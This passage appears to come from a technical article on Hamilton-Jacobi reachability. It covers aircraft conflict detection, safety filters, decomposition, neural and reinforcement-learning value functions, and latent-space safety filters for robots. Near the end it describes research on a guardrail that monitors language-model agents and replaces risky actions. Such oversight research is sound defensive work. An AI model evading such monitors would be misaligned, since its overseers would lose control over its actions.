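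The claim that the method detected every conflict is harder to assess than the small discrepancy in the counts. According to the slides, the researchers picked out pairs whose flight plans crossed and checked whether either aircraft entered the other's set. If one did, they looked in the radar data for a deviation from the planned path. An alarm followed by a deviation apparently counted as a detected conflict, and an alarm without one as a false alarm. Any missed conflict would be among the 1,555 pairs that raised no alarm, and the procedure as described does not include checking those pairs for deviations. Even if it did, a deviation could have had another cause, such as weather or a shortcut.

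Actual losses of separation would show whether a program misses conflicts, but recorded traffic contains almost none because controllers have already prevented them. For their 2004 paper *Performance Analysis of a Conflict Probe Utilizing Only State Vector Information*, Bilimoria, Paglione and Lee took almost eight hours of traffic from the Indianapolis control centre and shifted the flights in time relative to one another, so that aircraft that had passed safely now came too close. They matched the number and geometry of these artificial conflicts to those in a simulation without controllers. This gave them 546 known conflicts, so they could count the ones a program failed to predict.

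Their own program extended each aircraft's current velocity in a straight line. It missed many conflicts even less than five minutes ahead, partly because more than half of the aircraft pairs changed route or altitude shortly before they came close. A reachable set already allows for any turn, so a change of route should not make it miss a conflict, though a change of altitude could. A test on time-shifted tracks would have shown whether this advantage is real. The Oakland test is better evidence about false alarms. Two or three false alarms in about 1,600 pairs is a small number for a method that assumes the other pilot is trying to collide, although a false alarm would have looked correct if an aircraft had deviated for unrelated reasons.

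### Later work in aviation

Mitchell and colleagues proposed using the method to detect conflicts between aircraft at high altitude. Much of the later work in aviation uses the unsafe set to restrict what an aircraft may do or to judge whether a procedure is safe.

Softwalls, a project with Edward Lee and Adam Cataldo, used the reachable set as a safety filter, a component that overrides another controller only when the system is about to become unsafe. In Mitchell's demonstration, the evader tries to fly east while the pursuer keeps turning towards it. The filter allows the evader's chosen turn unless it would let the pursuer into the reachable set, in which case the filter changes the turn. It uses the slope of φ to choose the new direction, following the same rule that gave the Hamiltonian.

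Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues studied automatic landing in *Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation*. They computed the largest set of states from which a controller can keep the aircraft within its limits during descent, flare and touchdown, and the inputs that do so. Mitchell's slides describe a related problem with cockpit displays. From some states, a pilot may be able to land safely but not to abort the landing and climb away, and the display may not show enough information to identify those states.

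For drones, the problem is the number of aircraft, because each one adds state variables to the grid. One answer is to arrange the drones in platoons along aerial highways, where each vehicle mostly has to deal with its neighbours. *Low Altitude Flight Management* (2018) includes demonstrations of vehicles merging onto a highway, joining a platoon and reacting to an intruder. In another demonstration, pilots were told to try to make two vehicles collide.

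*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) considers an aircraft making an emergency descent in wind. Some limits are absolute, but the aircraft may exceed others as long as the total violation stays within a budget. An extra state variable tracks how much of the budget remains. The value function can then jump, a difficulty the 2005 formulation avoided, so the framework replaces it with a smoother approximation. The framework was tested in simulation, and none of the work described here reports air traffic controllers using reachable sets in regular service.

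Collision avoidance systems on board aircraft have a longer record. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, from the 1970s, has prevented several mid-air collisions, and ACAS X is its successor. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, also treat an encounter as a game between two independent players, but they use no grid. They write conditions on the positions and velocities as formulas, and use a theorem prover to prove that the aircraft has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision whenever the conditions hold. Such a proof covers every state that satisfies the formulas and has no rounding or interpolation error. However, a person has to find suitable formulas first, whereas the grid program computes the set from only the equations of motion and the target.

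## Later use: more dimensions and systems that learn

With 100 grid points per axis, a three-dimensional problem needs a million points and a six-dimensional one needs a trillion. Mitchell and colleagues called this exponential growth the primary weakness of their formulation. Later researchers either split the problem into smaller ones or trained a neural network instead of using a grid.

### Splitting the problem

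An early remedy was projection, which drops some state variables and lets player II choose their values. Mitchell and Tomlin (2002), in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections*, dropped the relative heading from the two-aircraft game. The pursuer can then change its heading instantly, unlike a real aircraft, so the computed unsafe set is too large rather than too small. The computation took less than a minute instead of about 20, even on a finer grid. Because the result no longer distinguishes between headings, the evader must keep as far from an aircraft flying alongside it as from an oncoming one. The size of the overestimate also depends on the choice of variables, and it became much larger when they rotated another example system by 45 degrees relative to the axes.

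Decomposition keeps all the variables but divides them among smaller systems. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, used the example of a car that moves at constant speed and has to avoid a square obstacle. Its state is two position coordinates and a heading. Each coordinate changes at a rate that depends only on the heading, so the problem splits into two smaller ones, each with one coordinate and the heading. The car is inside the square only if both coordinates are in range, so it can avoid the square at a given moment if it can keep either one out of range. The unsafe states for that moment are therefore those that are unsafe in both smaller problems. With 251 points per axis, the computation took about 80 minutes on the full grid of almost 16 million points and about 30 seconds on the two smaller grids, which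 have 126,000 points between them.

Chen and colleagues applied the technique to drone models with six and ten dimensions. The technique requires subsystems that do not depend on each other's private variables, which *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) calls "a strong assumption". With disturbances, the result can also be somewhat too cautious.

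Safety over a whole period is harder, because both coordinates must be in range at the same moment, and the smaller backward reachable tubes do not show when each one is in range. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the smaller sets separately for each moment and then take the union over all moments. They state that this gives the complete tube if none of the combined sets is empty, but that condition is not sufficient. In the earlier example, a point starts at −2, moves right at a speed between 1 and 2, and must cross the target |x| ≤ 0.1. If a second target covers everything beyond 100, no set is empty, because a point beyond 100 stays there. The point at −2 still has to cross the first target, but there is no single moment at which it must be inside, so the union omits it and the method classes it as safe.

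*Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, August 2026) splits the task instead of the state. For a task such as visiting several goals while avoiding obstacles, the method solves the last stage first, then uses its value function to define the goal of the stage before. The answer is exact even against an adversary, but each stage still needs a grid of the full dimension. If the goals may be visited in any order, the method needs a value function for every combination of remaining goals, which comes to 1,023 for ten goals.

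With an adversary, the theorem also requires that postponing the later stage never makes the task easier. In their counterexample, only the disturbance moves the system, and an obstacle is present for a limited time and counts only after the first goal is reached. The system can reach that goal either before the obstacle appears or after it has gone. If the disturbance keeps pushing the system to the right, the first chance works. If the disturbance turns the system back into the obstacle, the system is in position for the second chance. The task therefore always succeeds, but the stage-by-stage calculation classifies it as a failure because the choice of whether to count the first chance must be made when that chance occurs.

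Researchers also found ways to avoid a large grid for some kinds of problem. According to Bansal and colleagues, a formula for linear systems gives the value at a single state by optimisation, without a grid. Another method, FaSTrack, plans a path with a simple model and uses reachability to bound how far the real vehicle can stray from it. Bansal and colleagues describe a demonstration of FaSTrack with a ten-dimensional drone model.

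### A drone that learns under a safety filter

A learning controller has to try actions whose effects it has not yet learned, and on a real drone some of these cause crashes. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues used the reachable set as a safety filter for a small quadrotor learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. As in Softwalls, the filter lets the controller act while φ is positive and overrides it otherwise.

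Here φ is the value for a game of unlimited length, so it no longer depends on time. The learning algorithm can be of any kind and can change during the flight, because the override alone provides the guarantee. In theory, any input that keeps φ from falling would be enough at the boundary. Fisac and colleagues chose the input that raises φ most against the worst disturbance, to guard against errors in the model.

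Player II represents everything that the model leaves out, such as air pushed back up by the ground. Allowing player II too wide a range shrinks the safe region and leaves the drone little room to learn, but if the range is too narrow, the real disturbance can exceed it and the guarantee no longer applies.

Fisac and colleagues estimated the range from flight data. They assumed that the disturbance is an unknown but fixed function of the state, d(x), and measured it as the difference between the drone's observed motion and the motion the model predicted. They then fitted a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to these measurements. Before any data arrive, the distribution represents assumptions about how large d is likely to be and how quickly it varies from state to state. Each measurement narrows the distribution at nearby states and has little effect on distant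 ones. The fitted process gives a mean and a standard deviation for d at every state. An interval within two standard deviations of the mean, for example, contains the true value with a probability of about 95% if the assumptions behind the process are right. Player II may choose any disturbance in the interval, and the program recomputes φ as the intervals change.

The bound can still be wrong, but it only has to be right at some states. Suppose it holds wherever φ = 2. A drone that starts with φ above 2 must pass through one of these states before φ can fall below 2, and there the safe input keeps φ from falling. The drone therefore stays safe even if the bound is wrong everywhere else. The original argument assumed a correct bound throughout the permitted region.

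To use this fact, the filter compares new measurements with its predictions during the flight. If its confidence in the bound falls below a set minimum, it takes over early, while φ is still well above zero. Fisac and colleagues tested this check by switching on a fan the drone had never encountered. The drone retreated from the region where its predictions had failed, whereas without the check it could hit the ground even though the filter was working as designed. The fan also violated the assumption that the disturbance is a fixed function of the state, so the test went beyond what the theory covered.

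The drone learned to follow its path without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a single moving point. The original guarantee is now conditional. The drone is safe if the bound holds on one suitable level of φ, and the Gaussian process gives a probability that it does. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both the grid and the Gaussian process scale badly with dimension, and they used only low-dimensional examples.

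### A neural network instead of a grid

By 2017, several groups had trained neural networks to approximate φ for systems with two or three dimensions. The networks needed less memory than a grid, but Bansal and colleagues still listed their scaling and safety guarantees as open questions. Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin worked on scaling in *DeepReach* (2021), whose examples included a nine-dimensional problem in which three vehicles avoid one another. A grid with 100 points per axis would need 10¹⁸ points for that problem.

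DeepReach needs no solved examples to learn from. It picks random states and times and measures how badly the network's function φ_θ violates the equation there. The loss has two parts:

loss = |φ_θ(x, 0) − g(x)| + w · |min{ ∂φ_θ/∂t + H(x, ∇φ_θ), g(x) − φ_θ(x, t) }|.

The first part of the loss requires φ_θ to equal g at time 0. The second is another form of the 2005 equation, in which φ can never exceed g and must satisfy the game's Hamilton–Jacobi equation wherever φ is below g. The number w balances the two parts. Training starts at time 0 and gradually extends to longer games, as the grid computation does. The network uses sine functions internally because the loss depends on the network's slopes as well as its values, and sines have smooth slopes.

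The computed unsafe set can be wrong even when the loss is small. The loss is an average, so a large error in a small region barely affects it, and a collision may start in that region. The loss also measures how well a function satisfies the equation, and a function can satisfy it almost everywhere without being the value of the game. One such function is |x| − 1 − |t|, which the viscosity condition ruled out for the point on a line. It fails to satisfy the equation only at x = 0, where random samples almost never fall, so its loss would be zero.

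Albert Lin and Somil Bansal dealt with this in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2023) by testing the controller that the network produces. They class a state as safe only if φ_θ exceeds a margin δ. To decide how large δ should be, they draw states at random, simulate the controller from each, and use any failures to set the margin. This works even if φ_θ is inaccurate, because a simulation in which the controller avoids the target shows that the target can be avoided from that starting state.

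If δ is fixed before the test and a fraction ε of the supposedly safe states lead to a collision, the chance of seeing no collision in N independent runs is (1 − ε)ᴺ. About 13,800 runs without a collision therefore rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. The number of runs needed does not depend on the system's dimension, but it is larger if δ is chosen from the same runs.

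The 2005 theorem covers every state, whereas this statement allows a small fraction of exceptions and does not locate them. If the exceptions cluster near states the system often visits, its failure rate may be much higher than ε. Each simulation also tests only one disturbance, so in a game against an adversary the result depends on how well the simulated adversary plays.

### Learning the value from experience

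DeepReach still needs the equations of motion to calculate H. Reinforcement learning can do without them, because it learns from observed steps: the system was in state x, the controller chose a, and the next state was x′. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. Safety depends on the worst moment instead, since a large margin later does not make up for a collision now. Without an adversary, the value should satisfy

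φ(x) = min{ g(x), max over a of φ(x′) }.

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin after the best next step. But this equation has many solutions. For example, any constant below the smallest value of g satisfies it and would class every state as unsafe. A program that repeatedly applies the equation can settle on a wrong solution.

Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) with a discount factor λ between 0 and 1:

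φ(x) = (1 − λ) g(x) + λ min{ g(x), max over a of φ(x′) }.

This is the value of a game that ends at each step with probability 1 − λ. Each update multiplies the maximum difference between any two guesses at φ by at most λ. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution from any starting guess, and this solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1. They checked the results against exact and grid solutions for small systems, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions.

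The discount makes φ too optimistic, because the game may end before the collision happens. Suppose the margin is 5 now and will be −1 from the next step on, whatever the controller does. With λ = 0.8, the value is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the update classifies an unsafe state as safe. With λ = 0.9, the value is −0.4, which has the correct sign. Detecting collisions further in the future requires a λ even closer to 1.

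In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hsu and colleagues extended the update to tasks in which the system must reach a goal without entering the target set. Here the discount makes the computed value more cautious, because a game that ends early ends before the system has reached the goal. A positive value therefore still proves that the task is possible once the updates have fully converged. A neural network trained for a limited time gives no such proof, so Hsu and colleagues treat its output as untrusted. Before each action, a supervisor simulates the learned safety controller taking over afterwards, and allows the action only if the simulation ends safely. If the simulator is reliable, this check restores a firm guarantee.

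### Safety without equations of motion

Some failures are easy to recognise but hard to write as a function of positions and velocities. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm spilling the contents of a bag. The paper's system learns all the parts an engineer used to supply. A neural network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a world model predicts how this state changes after each action. A classifier trained on labelled examples of failure replaces g. Reinforcement learning with the discounted update then produces φ, and the filter overrides an action when φ becomes too low.

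They tested the filter in simulation and on a real robot arm, where it was used to stop both learned controllers and a human operator from spilling things or toppling objects. The update has the same form as before, but it now applies to the world model rather than the world itself. It also has no player II, so it assumes the model's prediction is correct.

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya and colleagues apply the same idea to language models that act for a user. Most guardrails for such models classify each output and block the ones that look harmful. Pandya and colleagues argue that harm often develops over several steps, and that refusing to act can be dangerous too, for instance when the model is driving a car. Their guardrail uses the model's internal representation to predict whether an action leads towards a state from which failure is unavoidable, and replaces risky actions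 with safer ones. In simulated driving and online commerce, it steered the agents away from failures such as collisions and bankruptcy while preserving their task performance.

One objection is that a worst-case guarantee means little when the model and the unsafe set are themselves learned. If the classifier's training data contain no examples of a certain kind of failure, φ can be high in a state that leads straight to it, and solving the game more accurately will not help. Fisac and colleagues had partly answered this objection in 2017, arguing that every guarantee depends on a model, even a hand-written one, so a system has to keep learning about its real behaviour to stay safe. But their filter could compare predicted and measured motion at every step. A robot that has never spilled anything in a certain way has no such measurement to show that its classifier misses that kind of spill.

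Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy address this problem more directly in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). They acknowledge that a latent filter can confidently class an unfamiliar danger as safe. They therefore measure the uncertainty of the world model's predictions and treat states above a certain threshold as failures, so that the reachability computation steers the robot away from them as it does from other failures. They set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to control how often a test is wrong. In simulation and on a real arm, the filter detected risky situations early and chose actions that kept the robot in familiar ones. The protection now depends on high uncertainty in unfamiliar states, which is a weaker requirement than predicting every failure correctly, though a model's predictions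 can also be wrong when its uncertainty is low.
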